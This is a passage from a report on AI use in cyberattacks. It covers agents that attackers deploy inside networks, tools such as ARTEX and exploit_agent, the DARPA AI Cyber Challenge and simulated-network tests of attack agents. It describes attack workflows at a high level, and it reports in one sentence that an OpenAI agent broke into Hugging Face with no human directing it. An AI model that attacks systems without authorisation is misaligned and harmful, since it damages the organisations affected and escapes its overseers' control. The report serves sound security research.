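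The best evidence that the intruder used a language model is that the intruder relied on things that did not exist. The intruder tried to enter cloud accounts using three account IDs that did not belong to the organisation. Two were runs of ascending and descending digits, and the third may belong to an unrelated AWS customer. A script the intruder stored also tried to download training software from a non-existent page under Anthropic's name. Models often invent plausible details like these. However, manuals commonly use a run of ascending digits as a placeholder, and a hurried person could have run an example without replacing it, although the non-existent page is harder to explain that way.

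Brucato and Clark also point to how quickly the intruder produced code with full comments and careful error handling. The final version of the code that gained administrator rights named a particular user in the victim's account, so the intruder must have edited it during the attack, but a person can change one name in a prepared script in seconds. The comments were in Serbian, which they take as a hint of the intruder's origin, although a model will write comments in any language the user requests. The intruder also named one session "claude-session", but later ran several Claude models on the victim's account, so the name may refer to that stolen access rather than to a tool used in the attack.

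A model probably wrote much of the code. The authors also believe that the intruder used models to "make real-time decisions", but the logs aren't enough to determine whether this happened. An intruder who pasted results into a chatbot and followed its advice could have left much the same traces as an agent.

### Where the FortiGate intruder gave up

Amazon's investigators had better evidence in early 2026, because they found a publicly accessible server where an intruder had stored AI-generated attack plans, stolen device settings and the source code of custom tools. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, a Russian-speaking criminal or small group got into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February. FortiGate devices are Fortinet firewalls that also let staff connect to the network remotely. The intruder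 tried common passwords on internet-facing login pages that lacked multi-factor authentication. Amazon did not see the intruder exploit any flaw in the devices.

The 600 devices belonged to fewer than 600 organisations, since Amazon found clusters that seemed to have a single owner or service provider. Amazon does not say how many of these break-ins went beyond the devices, only that the intruder compromised the Active Directory systems of "multiple organizations".

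The stolen settings contained passwords and a map of the network, which the intruder used to connect to the internal network. A custom program then took the list of networks from the device, looked for services, identified the domain controllers, checked web services for known flaws and produced a ranked list of targets. AI models had helped to write this program, but it followed the same steps everywhere, so it was closer to Caldera than to an AI agent. In the compromises that Amazon confirmed, the intruder copied the complete database of Active Directory credentials. The intruder also tried to spread to other machines and targeted backup servers, as extortion gangs do before they encrypt a network, but Amazon doesn't report any encryption.

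The intruder used models from at least two commercial services, mainly for programming and advice. The intruder used one service for most of the planning and tool-building, and another for help when stuck inside a particular network. Once, the intruder gave a model the full layout of a victim's network, including working credentials, and asked for a plan to reach systems that the existing tools could not.

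Such plans often failed. In its notes, the intruder recorded services that the victims had patched, closed ports, and flaws that didn't apply to the victims' software. In its final assessment of one victim, it called the most important systems "well-protected". Amazon found that the intruder could not repair a failed exploit or improvise, and that it moved on to easier targets. The models' instructions were technically accurate, but the person following them got stuck when a network didn't match the plan. An agent that read the error messages itself might have got further with the same plan.

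Amazon's analysts also saw signs of AI in the code. Its comments merely restated function names, its author had put more effort into formatting than functionality, and it failed in unusual cases. A beginner's code can have the same flaws, so the attack plans and the request for help were much stronger evidence of AI use than the code's style.

### What exposed servers show about failed attacks

In July 2026, Unit 42, the research and incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described another attacker whose files had been exposed, this time because his own AI agent had started a file server in the wrong folder. In IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*, Andy Piazza, a director at Unit 42, said his team could read the instructions to the models and watch the attacker "testing and trying various attacks".

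The attacker sent the agent instructions through a messaging app, and the agent worked alone from there. Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026) describes one session in which the agent found 84 internet-facing servers running a particular AI application. Only one looked vulnerable, and the attack on it failed because it required a setting that the owner had not switched on. The agent rated the application a poor target and chose a more widely used one. Unit 42 estimated that the agent did target analysis in minutes that would have taken hundreds of hours by hand.

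None of the autonomous attacks compromised a target, but three of the attacker's manual attacks succeeded. Help Net Security counts more than 460 targets of the manual attacks, while IT Brew applies the same figure to manual and autonomous attacks together. On either count, fewer than 1% of the attempts are known to have succeeded. Unit 42 nevertheless called the workflow "a functional, end-to-end autonomous offensive capability". The agent did complete the reconnaissance and launch the exploits without help, but that description is generous because none of those exploits led to a compromise.

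Attackers' exposed servers are the only source outside the AI companies that regularly preserves failed attempts and human instructions. The sample is biased, because these files come from attackers who don't protect their own machines and who may be less skilled than average at intrusion. A disciplined espionage group could use agents far more effectively and leave no such record.

### Agents that took over after the break-in

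Two cases from 2026 show more of what an agent can do inside a network. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated the first in the second quarter of the year. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of agents there. The criminal used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a file of instructions to plan, build and run a mass credential-harvesting campaign in under six hours. The agents managed the scanning, fixed errors as they arose and collected thousands of credentials. These belonged to third parties, so the agents were using the organisation's systems to attack others rather than moving deeper into its network.

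The second case did involve movement within one organisation. Cruz, Bareil and colleagues (2026), in *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack*, describe an intruder who used agents to breach a company's network within hours. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours*, the intruder got in through a public web service. Agents then mapped the internal services, and other agents searched the company's code for passwords that programmers had left there. According to the Japanese outlet ITmedia's *2週間の侵入作業を10時間未満に圧縮 AIエージェント“フル活用”の攻撃の全貌*, one exposed token opened the company's secrets store, which held administrator credentials, and from there the intruder obtained keys to the company's cloud. A person set the goals. An attempt to plant a back door in the company's infrastructure settings failed because rules protected those files from changes.

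Unit 42 concluded that this took less than ten hours, compared with about two weeks for people. News Anyway's *AI-Powered Script Kiddies Now Match State-Sponsored Hackers, Unit 42 Warns* (2026) specifies that the comparison was with a team of penetration testers, who attack an organisation with its permission. Testers keep to agreed hours and take care not to break anything, so criminals without AI would probably have needed less than two weeks.

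The responders inferred the use of agents partly from parallel streams of activity and from structured files that served as the agents' memory between sessions. The intruder also left an 80-page audit of the company's weaknesses. During the ransom negotiations, the intruder claimed to have used the most advanced AI models and special attack frameworks. The claim is the weakest evidence in the case because extortionists profit from seeming formidable.

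Unit 42's broadest evidence, published on 24 November 2026, is *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), which describes attackers who used agents to automate intrusions. According to *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026), Dekel and Fakterman found more than ten such campaigns between July and September, against targets that included government, logistics and manufacturing. In each, the attackers planted a web shell, a small program that lets an intruder control a web server remotely, and then handed the work to an agent.

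The agents carried out internal discovery, credential harvesting, privilege escalation and lateral movement. People supplied the initial access and the objective, and made the larger decisions, such as telling an agent to target the payment system. In one campaign, an agent tried five ways to escalate its privileges after earlier attempts had failed. In another, an agent took over a Linux server, used stolen credentials to reach a Windows server and began planting web shells there within two minutes. Over the next 26 minutes, it planted them in more than 40 locations, which may be folders rather than separate machines.

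This is the clearest public evidence from outside the AI companies that agents have moved between machines in real attacks. People and agents divided the work much as they did in GTG-1002's campaign, except that people did the break-in themselves.

Speed was one sign of an agent. The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds while a person was in control and 1.4 seconds after an agent took over. An ordinary script could match that speed, as it could GTG-1002's request rate, so the varied commands and the changes of method after a failure are better evidence of an agent.

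One agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity over two days, an average of one every 10 or 11 seconds. Another campaign involved 8,000 commands over 12 days, an average of about one every two minutes. If its agent also worked in quick bursts, it was idle for most of the 12 days, perhaps waiting for a person.

The agents also left section headings in their commands, very detailed comments and, in more than half the campaigns, notes that explained their reasoning. Such notes show that a model wrote a script, but a person could still have run it by pasting it into a terminal with its comments. A model could also have written a script that has no such notes. If Unit 42's analysts found the campaigns by looking for these traces, they would have missed agents that left none.

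### Attack frameworks that anyone can download

By the autumn of 2026, attackers could use several free frameworks, including CyberStrikeAI, PentAGI, HexStrike AI and Cairn, instead of building their own as GTG-1002 had. Most are open-source tools for penetration testers. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) covers attackers who used Cairn.

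ARTEX attracted the most attention. A developer called Autumn-27 released it in July 2026, and attackers were using it by August, according to an FBI alert issued on 13 November. ARTEX has no model of its own, so users connect it to one. They state an objective in plain language, and agents turn it into commands. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* quotes the FBI's finding that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, above all the cheap DeepSeek Flash family. Reports from American AI companies would not cover that use.

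The developer withdrew ARTEX on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version are still in circulation. NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* adds that researchers found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet in early November. Some may belong to legitimate testers, and a careful attacker would not expose a panel at all, so the number of attackers could be higher or lower than 1,600.

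According to the FBI, some intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. That time includes reconnaissance, initial access and privilege escalation, but not necessarily lateral movement.

Accounts of the largest case contradict one another. In October, attackers compromised the backup service of ConnectWise, a company whose software other firms use to manage their customers' computers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that this gave access to more than 2,250 of the customers' Microsoft 365 environments, which hold an organisation's email and documents. But the FBI statement quoted in Anews' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026) refers to "attempted authentication". Most of the attempts seem to have failed, as iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports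 that the security firm Huntress identified at least 162 compromised environments, about 7% of the total.

Reports also conflict on how many targets were breached by Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group that the security company CrowdStrike tracks. According to iAfrica, CrowdStrike found that the group had used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and compromised at least nine. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports about 140 breached targets in 11 days. The two outlets may be counting different things, such as organisations and individual systems, or one may have mistaken attempts for breaches, as CyberScoop first did with GTG-1002.

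If the lower figures are right, ARTEX fails against most of its targets, but as with GTG-1002, failures matter little when each attempt takes little effort. In South Korea, a Chinese-speaking attacker used ARTEX with Claude Code against three banks and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. Police there also arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations, and most of those attacks involved ARTEX.

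### What ran without people in Google's case

On 16 November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant described a framework called exploit_agent, which they had found on another exposed server. It monitors popular web applications for security updates and compares the code before and after each update to identify the flaw the developer fixed. It then writes an exploit and runs it without human approval. Patches already exist for these flaws, so they are not zero-days, but many organisations take days or weeks to install them.

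Google wrote that hackers had automated "vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop for the first time". That covers the steps up to initial access. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, went further and described an attack that AI had run from end to end, but the words he quotes from Google don't support that. The server did hold scripts for internal discovery, for guessing passwords and for installing web shells. Their presence isn't evidence that an agent decided to run them, and the intruder may have started each one by hand.

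The evidence that exploit_agent worked is also incomplete. The server contained data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google gives no victim count and doesn't link the stolen data to an exploit the framework wrote. Kelli Vanderlee, a Google analyst, made a stronger claim in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, calling the case the first her group had identified of hackers using models to automate the whole sequence, from finding a flaw to exploiting it for unauthorised access.

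Automatic exploit-writing can easily go wrong. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that hundreds of non-working exploits appeared online after the developers of PHP, a common web programming language, fixed two flaws on 21 October. Google suspected that models had written the exploits. No success rate is available for exploit_agent, so outsiders cannot tell how often it succeeds.

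Google's forecast supports the narrower reading. Google wrote in its September report that it "has not yet observed threat actors deploying fully autonomous pipelines" against real targets. In November, it expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, so it probably did not think exploit_agent had already carried one out. Google's page *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* has a bolder headline, but it advertises a Google security product.

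The company also judged that the current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". They produce a lot of traffic and leave recognisable traces in their code, so defenders who look for such activity have a good chance of noticing it. The FBI made the same point about ARTEX but warned that its speed leaves little time to respond. An alarm at midnight would not help Norlake Freight if nobody read it until eight, five hours after an intruder had gained privileged access. An intelligence service that wants to read a ministry's mail for years would lose more from being detected than it would gain from speed, which may be why the published cases include so many criminals. Google expects the frameworks to become stealthier as the tools and models improve.

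### Faster intrusions and the evidence for AI

If agents were already doing much of attackers' work, intrusions in general should be getting faster, and Unit 42's figures suggest they are. Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* reports that the average time from initial access to exfiltration fell from nine days in 2021 to two days in 2024. In one in five cases, the intruder took data within an hour. Unit 42's next annual report covered more than 750 serious incidents and, according to News Anyway, found that attacks had become four times faster in a year.

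Palo Alto Networks links the fall from nine days to two with the arrival of AI, but the dates make this doubtful. ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022, and in 2024 hackers were still using chatbots mostly for advice. Other changes could have produced the same fall. A gang that buys working credentials from another criminal can skip some early steps, and one that steals data without encrypting anything has less to do. Social engineering and stolen credentials accounted for 65% of initial access in Unit 42's 2026 report, and an intruder with a valid password doesn't need AI to move quickly. Better detection would also shorten the average if defenders now interrupt the slow intrusions that used to last for weeks.

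The measure is also a poor guide to lateral movement, because it covers the time from the first foothold to the theft of data, and some intruders find what they want on the first machine. To separate the effect of AI, responders would have to compare intrusions that show signs of an agent with similar ones that show none. Unit 42 has compared the timing of people and agents on single commands, but nobody has published such a comparison for whole intrusions.

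Unit 42 also simulated a ransomware attack that used AI at every stage and got from initial compromise to exfiltration in 25 minutes. It described this as a hundredfold increase in speed, which is roughly correct compared with the two-day average for real intrusions. But in real intrusions, attackers sleep, wait for buyers and search networks they have never seen. The simulation shows how fast an AI-assisted attack can be when Unit 42's own staff set it up. Attacks can also be fast without AI, as NotPetya was.

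### The British forecast for 2027

In May 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged that fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks were unlikely before 2027, and that skilled people would need to remain involved until then. The published record up to November 2026 is consistent with that forecast. People chose the targets in the GTG-1002 campaign, broke in by hand in the Unit 42 campaigns and set the goals in the ten-hour intrusion. The system with the least human involvement, exploit_agent, automated initial access. Google's forecast period for fully autonomous attacks starts in February 2027, just after the period covered by the British forecast.

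Whether the forecast holds depends largely on what counts as "advanced". Even before language models existed, a program could guess passwords, enter a poorly protected server and copy whatever it found without human involvement. The forecast would fail only if an agent did this against a well-defended organisation, including the steps at which the FortiGate intruder gave up. Sysdig took more than two months to publish its case, so a fully automated attack in late 2026 might not become public until well into 2027.

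In the summer of 2026, Otto notes, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, the platform from which LAMEHUG had obtained its commands, without appearing to aim at specific targets. The incident fits the British agency's forecast badly. The agency was predicting what hostile groups would do, and no such group was behind this attack. But the agent broke into a real company without a human attacker directing it, and the forecast had seemed safest on that point.

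## The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge and automated vulnerability discovery

Intruders without a working password often get in through a software flaw, and exploit_agent automated part of the search for such flaws. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the largest public test of how well AI systems find them. Its AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for defenders, ran from 2023 to 2025 and offered $29.5 million in prizes. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final.

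### The task

Each team built a system that had to work without human help. The system received the source code of a real open-source project, such as the network analyser Wireshark, in which the organisers had planted flaws. It had to find the flaws and prove they were real by producing inputs that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave. It also had to write patches that prevented this without breaking anything else.

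Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed the final in *SoK*, using the organisers' records and the code of all seven systems. Many of the authors had competed, several for the winning team. They count 63 planted flaws across 48 scored challenges. In 16 challenges, a flaw could be anywhere in the project. In the other 32, the system also received a recent change to the code and had to find what the change had broken.

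A patch earned up to six points, and a proof that a flaw existed earned up to two. Systems could also earn points by judging reports of suspected flaws, some of which were false, and by linking the proofs, patches and reports that concerned the same flaw. Late answers earned less, and wrong ones lowered the score.

The teams could not interact with their systems after installing them in the cloud, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on the winners' patching software. But people had already prepared every scored project by supplying build instructions and at least one test harness, a small program that feeds input to part of the project. The organisers did not score five other challenges, which came without a harness.

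### Team Atlanta: fuzzers with help from models

Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the contest. *ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han et al., 2025) describes the team's system. When a project arrived, a manager program compiled it in several versions, set a budget for computing and language models, and started searching for vulnerabilities.

Much of the search was fuzzing, which runs a program on huge numbers of slightly altered inputs, keeps the ones that reach new code and records any crashes. ATLANTIS ran several fuzzers in parallel and passed useful inputs between them, because each fuzzer does well on different programs. Program analysis, which traces how a program's parts call one another and where data can flow, steered some of the fuzzers towards suspicious code.

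A fuzzer that changes inputs at random rarely produces a valid spreadsheet or a correctly encoded web address, so it may never get past the code that checks the format. ATLANTIS therefore used language models to analyze the code and write small programs that generated suitable inputs.

When an input caused a crash, the manager repeated the run in a copy of the organisers' environment and compared the crash with earlier ones to avoid counting the same flaw twice. It sent each new proof to a group of patching agents, which looked for the cause and rewrote the code. The system then rebuilt the program with the patch and ran the proof and the project's own tests against it. The team's incomplete logs of the final show 1,003 proofs, of which 118 passed verification, and 47 patches, of which 41 passed.

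### Theori: models with fuzzers in reserve

Theori, an American and South Korean company that came third, chose what it called an "LLM-first" design. In its system, RoboDuck, language models examined the code directly, one function at a time or several files together, and listed possible flaws. A conventional analysis program added its own list, but Theori (2025) put that program's false alarm rate at around 99.9%.

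RoboDuck sorted these reports in two stages. A model first estimated how likely each report was to be real, for about $0.001 per report. An agent then studied the most promising fifth, for about $0.50 each. Sorting 10,000 reports this way would cost about $1,010, compared with $5,000 if the agent studied them all.

Another agent then tried to write a proof. It had tools to ask questions about the code, run the program in a debugger and test its attempts. Three models worked on each proof in parallel, and the first success stopped the others. Meanwhile, other agents wrote patches. RoboDuck also ran ordinary fuzzers and gave them the agents' attempts as starting inputs. Sometimes a fuzzer then crashed the program before the agent did.

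Trail of Bits, the New York security company that came second, relied on models less than Theori did. According to Zhang and colleagues, its experts broke the work into fixed steps and used mid-priced models only where conventional tools were not enough.

The final scores were 392.8 for Team Atlanta, 219.4 for Trail of Bits and 210.7 for Theori, but they don't show which design is better. Theori took more risks. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), based on interviews with the teams, reports that Theori allowed up to two speculative patches for every one backed by a proof, while Team Atlanta had disabled patches that lacked one. Only 32% of Theori's patches were correct, compared with 84% of Team Atlanta's. Without the penalties for wrong answers, Theori would have come second.

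Reliability mattered even more. Trail of Bits scored little after the third of the final's seven phases, and Theori scored little after the fourth. Zhang and colleagues think the likely cause was a Wireshark challenge whose compiled files took up about a terabyte of disk space. They conclude that a system that applied standard techniques without breaking down would have finished in the top three.

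### Results, and a total that changed

DARPA (2024) announced the semifinal results in August 2024. The final's scored round began in late June 2025, and DARPA announced the final results on 8 August.

| | Semifinal | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |
| Patches for real flaws | Not reported | 11 |
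| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |

Andrew Carney, who managed the contest for DARPA, said on stage in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* that the systems had found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%. He based these percentages on 54 flaws found and 43 patched out of 70. According to an editor's note to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the contest's administrator later reviewed the total and reduced it to 63. Zhang and colleagues also count 63, so the correct figures are 86% and 68%. DARPA does not say why the seven flaws were removed.

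The corrected announcement still wrongly says that the systems patched 68% of "the vulnerabilities identified". They patched 43 of the 54 they identified, which is 80%, and the 68% is the share of all planted flaws. As a share of the flaws found, patching rose from 68% in the semifinal to 80% in the final, a much smaller improvement than the rise from 25% to 68% as a share of all planted flaws.

These totals also combine the work of all seven finalists. Team Atlanta's system found 43 flaws and patched 31 of them, while Trail of Bits' found 28 and patched 19. The team counts may include some real flaws. In the semifinal, nearly 40 systems worked on five projects. Because the two rounds were different tests, the improvement isn't a precise measure of how much the technology advanced in a year.

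The real flaws are better evidence of what such systems can do outside a contest, because nobody had designed them to be found. Twelve of the 18 were in Java code and six in C, and all 11 patches were for Java. One project's developers had already found and fixed one of the C flaws on their own. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in ten projects, of which the systems patched 12, just under half, but they don't explain the increase.

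DARPA also reported that the systems analysed 54 million lines of code. According to Zhang and colleagues' figures, the projects in the scored challenges contain about 9.6 million lines in total, half of them in Wireshark, so DARPA probably counted a project again each time it appeared in a new challenge.

### What each success cost

The seven teams spent $359,000 in the final, $82,000 (23%) on language models and the rest on computing. Carney put the average cost at about $152 per successful task. A successful task could be a proof of a flaw, a patch, a correct judgement of a report or a correct bundle of linked answers, so one flaw could count several times.

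Even so, the average of $152 per success looks too low, because at that rate $359,000 would pay for about 2,360 successes. The submission figures in Zhang and colleagues' review imply only about 430 correct answers without duplicates, at roughly $830 each. DARPA may have counted duplicates, since one finalist's system submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

Dividing the total by the 79 different flaws the systems found, both planted and real, gives about $4,500 per flaw. This includes the cost of patching and of running seven systems on the same code, but not the cost of building the systems, for which each finalist received $2 million after the semifinal. An attacker who obtained a finished system would avoid most of that building cost.

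### What the models added

Zhang and colleagues tested how hard the planted flaws were to find by running ordinary fuzzers, without any language model, on the parts of the projects that contained them. In three runs of up to six hours, the fuzzers found 34 of the 63 flaws. They found 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java, where inputs often have to follow more complicated rules.

Of the 54 flaws the contest systems found, the fuzzers had missed 22, about 40%. The researchers credit most of this gain to language models, which could work out file formats and conditions that random changes to an input would almost never satisfy. But 15 of the 22 were in challenges where the system was given a recent code change, and the models were most useful when they had a rough location to search. Both the fuzzers and the contest systems missed some flaws that required several cryptographic steps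 in a row. The contest systems failed on these because the models' small errors added up.

The researchers also tested two patching agents, one of them Claude Code, on the same flaws. Among patches that passed every automatic test, experts judged 38% of Claude Code's and 46% of the other agent's to be wrong. Some only hid the crash, while others changed what the program did. The two leading contest systems did better, with error rates of 16% and 21%.

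Such errors matter to a defender, who has to keep using the patched program, whereas an attacker does not need to patch anything. In that respect the contest set a harder task than an attacker faces, but it also left out much of what an attack involves.

### From a crash to an intrusion

Suppose one of these systems finds a flaw in a program that reads shipping documents, and Norlake Freight uses that program. The system has an input that crashes a test harness on its own machine. To exploit the flaw at Norlake, an intruder would first have to learn that the company runs the program, and which version. The flaw would also have to be in code that an outsider can reach, for example by emailing a document.

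After finding a bug, an attacker still has to write an exploit. Many crashes only stop a program, and modern computers have protections that make it hard to turn a crash into control of the machine. Carney told his audience that a vulnerability is sometimes just a bug that somebody has spent more time on than anyone would expect. The AI Cyber Challenge did not require that extra work. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, required systems to both exploit and patch flaws, but only in simplified programs on an operating system made for that contest.

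A working exploit would give the group initial access to one of Norlake's machines. The contest had no live target to investigate, no credentials to steal and no network to cross. Its results are therefore evidence about preparing an exploit, not about how well the same systems would handle internal discovery or lateral movement. Many intruders also get in without exploiting a software vulnerability, as the FortiGate intruder did.

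Finding software flaws suits automation better than moving through a network, because a crash is a quick and fairly reliable sign that the system has found one. An agent on a victim's network may have no similar way to check whether it has found anything valuable.

### Attackers and source code

All seven systems depended on source code. They used it to build versions of each program that stop at the first memory error, and their language models needed it to interpret what the program does. Attackers often have only the compiled program. They can run fuzzers on it and use other tools to reconstruct approximate source code, but the work is slower and the result is harder to read. The contest did not measure how well the systems would perform without source code. When a company keeps software on its own servers, as Norlake does with its stock-control program, an outsider may not have even the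 compiled program. Commercial AI testers such as XBOW, which look for flaws in running websites, are more relevant there.

Anyone, including attackers, can download the source code of much important software. The AI Cyber Challenge used curl, systemd and Log4j, which companies run on their own servers and build into their products. A flaw in such a component can expose many organisations whose own code is secret.

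The challenges based on code changes also resemble the work of exploit_agent, which compared old and new code to find the flaw that an update had fixed. The contest systems looked for flaws that a change had introduced, but in both cases the change narrowed the search, and this is where the models helped most.

GTG-10007's agents produced possible zero-days in network appliances, whose code manufacturers often keep secret. This is the best sign that the skill carries over to closed-source software, but Anthropic did not say how many of the possible zero-days became working exploits.

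### The released systems

DARPA required all seven finalists to publish their systems so that defenders could use them. More than six months later, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found the systems "largely unusable outside their original teams". Team Atlanta's system needed more than 20 virtual machines and could not take on new projects outside the contest's cloud environment, which had shut down.

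That judgement is too harsh for some of the other systems. The researchers' own comparison lists standalone versions of three systems, and Trail of Bits (2025) says its system, Buttercup, can run on a laptop. Chin and colleagues, most of whom work at Georgia Tech, were also presenting a replacement, OSS-CRS, a free framework that runs contest systems on a single machine and limits what each may spend on language models.

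The researchers moved the flaw-finding parts of Team Atlanta's system to the new framework and ran them on eight open-source projects, for up to 24 hours each and with a limit of $50 per project for language models. The system found ten previously unknown flaws, three of them serious. By publication, the projects' developers had fixed three of the ten and confirmed another, but had not responded about the other six. The language models cost at most $400 in total, or $40 per flaw, far less than the average in the final. That excludes the cost of computing and of the time of the researchers, who reviewed every patch by hand before sending it to the developers.

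OSS-CRS still needs source code and at least one harness for each project. It works with the format of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests more than 1,000 open-source projects. Someone has to prepare any project outside that collection. Georgia Tech (2026) announced in April that the team was working with the Linux Foundation and the Open Source Security Foundation to bring the systems into wider use.

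Making the AI Cyber Challenge systems easier to run helps attackers as well as defenders. The developers of Team Atlanta's system took between one and just over four working days to adapt each of its three parts. Outsiders would need longer, but a capable group could probably do it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could adapt the designs to produce exploits automatically, but argue that the systems benefit defenders overall because they repair flaws as well as find them. That benefit depends on developers accepting the patches and users installing them, which can take weeks even when a system writes the patch in 45 minutes.

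Attackers may not need the contest's software. The finalists used models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues point to the "striking performance" of newer models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in finding and repairing flaws. They expect stronger models to make much simpler systems possible.

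## Experiments with AI agents in simulated networks

The AI Cyber Challenge ended where an intrusion would begin. To study what an agent does from that point on, researchers put it in a simulated network called a cyber range, give it a goal and record every action. These experiments also show how often agents fail, whereas provider reports and incident investigations mostly describe intrusions that somebody noticed.

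### Why a network is harder to test than a puzzle

Most tests of models' hacking skills use separate puzzles, like the 50 that Rodriguez and colleagues gave to Gemini. A typical puzzle has one machine or program with one flaw. A test of lateral movement needs several machines, and the agent has to remember what it collected on each. At Norlake Freight, the password in the shared folder only helps the intruders when they try it on the warehouse servers, perhaps hundreds of commands later. The agent also has to recognise when a machine leads nowhere and go back.

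Small error rates compound over a long chain of steps. If an agent had a 95% chance of completing each of 32 necessary steps and could not retry any of them, it would complete all 32 in only 19% of attempts. An agent with a 99% chance at each step would do so in 72%. A test made up of separate puzzles would barely distinguish the two agents.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found that a model can score almost perfectly on separate tasks and still often fail on a simulated network. AISI's six longest separate tasks would each take an expert at least eight hours. According to the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth too once the testers removed a limit on how much text it could process. On a simulated network that would take an expert about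 20 hours, the same model succeeded in three of ten attempts. The comparison isn't exact, because the network is a longer job.

Testing on networks is also expensive and slow. Singer, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *On the Feasibility of Using LLMs to Execute Multistage Network Attacks*, calculated that testing every combination of nine attack systems, ten models and 40 networks five times could cost $270,000 and take 937 days. Researchers therefore test only a few combinations, and most of the success rates below come from three to ten attempts.

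### Incalmo: the model plans and other software acts

Singer and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, first tested models that wrote their own commands, which a program ran on an attacking machine with the usual tools installed. In an early version of the paper, three models each made five attempts on ten networks of 25 to 50 machines. The best result was a single run in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 copied out one of 25 files. PentestGPT, a system that advises a human operator, achieved none of the goals. The models were reliable only at reconnaissance.

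The researchers then built Incalmo, which separates planning from execution. The model chooses among five tasks: scan a network, search a machine for information, move to another machine, gain more rights on a machine, or exfiltrate data. Conventional software carries out the task. To move to a particular server, for example, the software looks up the server's known flaws, picks a matching exploit from a library and runs it. Incalmo also keeps a database of information about each machine and can list possible routes to a target. The model can query this database as needed, so it doesn't have to keep every scan result in its context window.

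One of the networks imitates that of Equifax, the American credit agency that hackers breached in 2017. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 used Incalmo to scan the outer network and take over a web server, which turned out to be a dead end. The model then chose another web server, where Incalmo found login details in plain text. These gave access to the databases, and Incalmo copied the data out through the web server. Copying the data from all 48 databases took 54 minutes.

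A later version of the paper has more networks and newer models. The researchers call the set of 40 networks MHBench.

| | Early version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 10, with 25–50 machines | 40, with 22–50 machines |
| Model writes its own commands: at least one goal reached | 1 of 10 | 3 of 40 |
| Model uses Incalmo: at least one goal reached | 9 of 10 | 37 of 40 |
| Model uses Incalmo: all goals reached | 5 of 10 | 9 of 40 |

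Systems performed much better with Incalmo in both versions of the study. The later version counts a network as a success if the system reached at least one goal, such as an important file or server, in at least one of five attempts. Incalmo succeeded in 93% of the networks by that measure. It reached every goal in only 23%, even with the results of all five attempts combined, so a single attempt may have reached fewer. That share was higher in the early version, at 50%, probably because the later version added 30 networks with different layouts and a different kind of goal. Incalmo was fairly reliable at reaching at least one goal, which it did in all five attempts on 28 of the 40 networks.

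### Where the difficulty lay

Singer and colleagues conclude that having Incalmo write the commands matters more than model size. On ten of the networks, small models with Incalmo reached at least one goal on nine networks, while larger models that wrote their own commands did so on two.

Part of the difficulty was writing correct commands. The best existing system made mistakes in 6 to 41% of the tasks that could have advanced the attack. But 47 to 90% of its work was irrelevant to the goal, such as guessing passwords or attacking services that had no vulnerability. Other systems made odder mistakes, such as covering their tracks on the attacker's own computer.

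Another experiment suggests that writing commands was only part of the problem. The researchers replaced Incalmo's five broad tasks with 19 smaller ready-made actions, such as reading a file or running a particular exploit. The models no longer had to write those commands, yet none of the ten models reached any goal in any of the ten networks. They could not combine the small actions into a working attack. Incalmo's single task of moving to a server includes finding the flaw, running the exploit and setting up a lasting connection, so the models do not have to combine those steps themselves.

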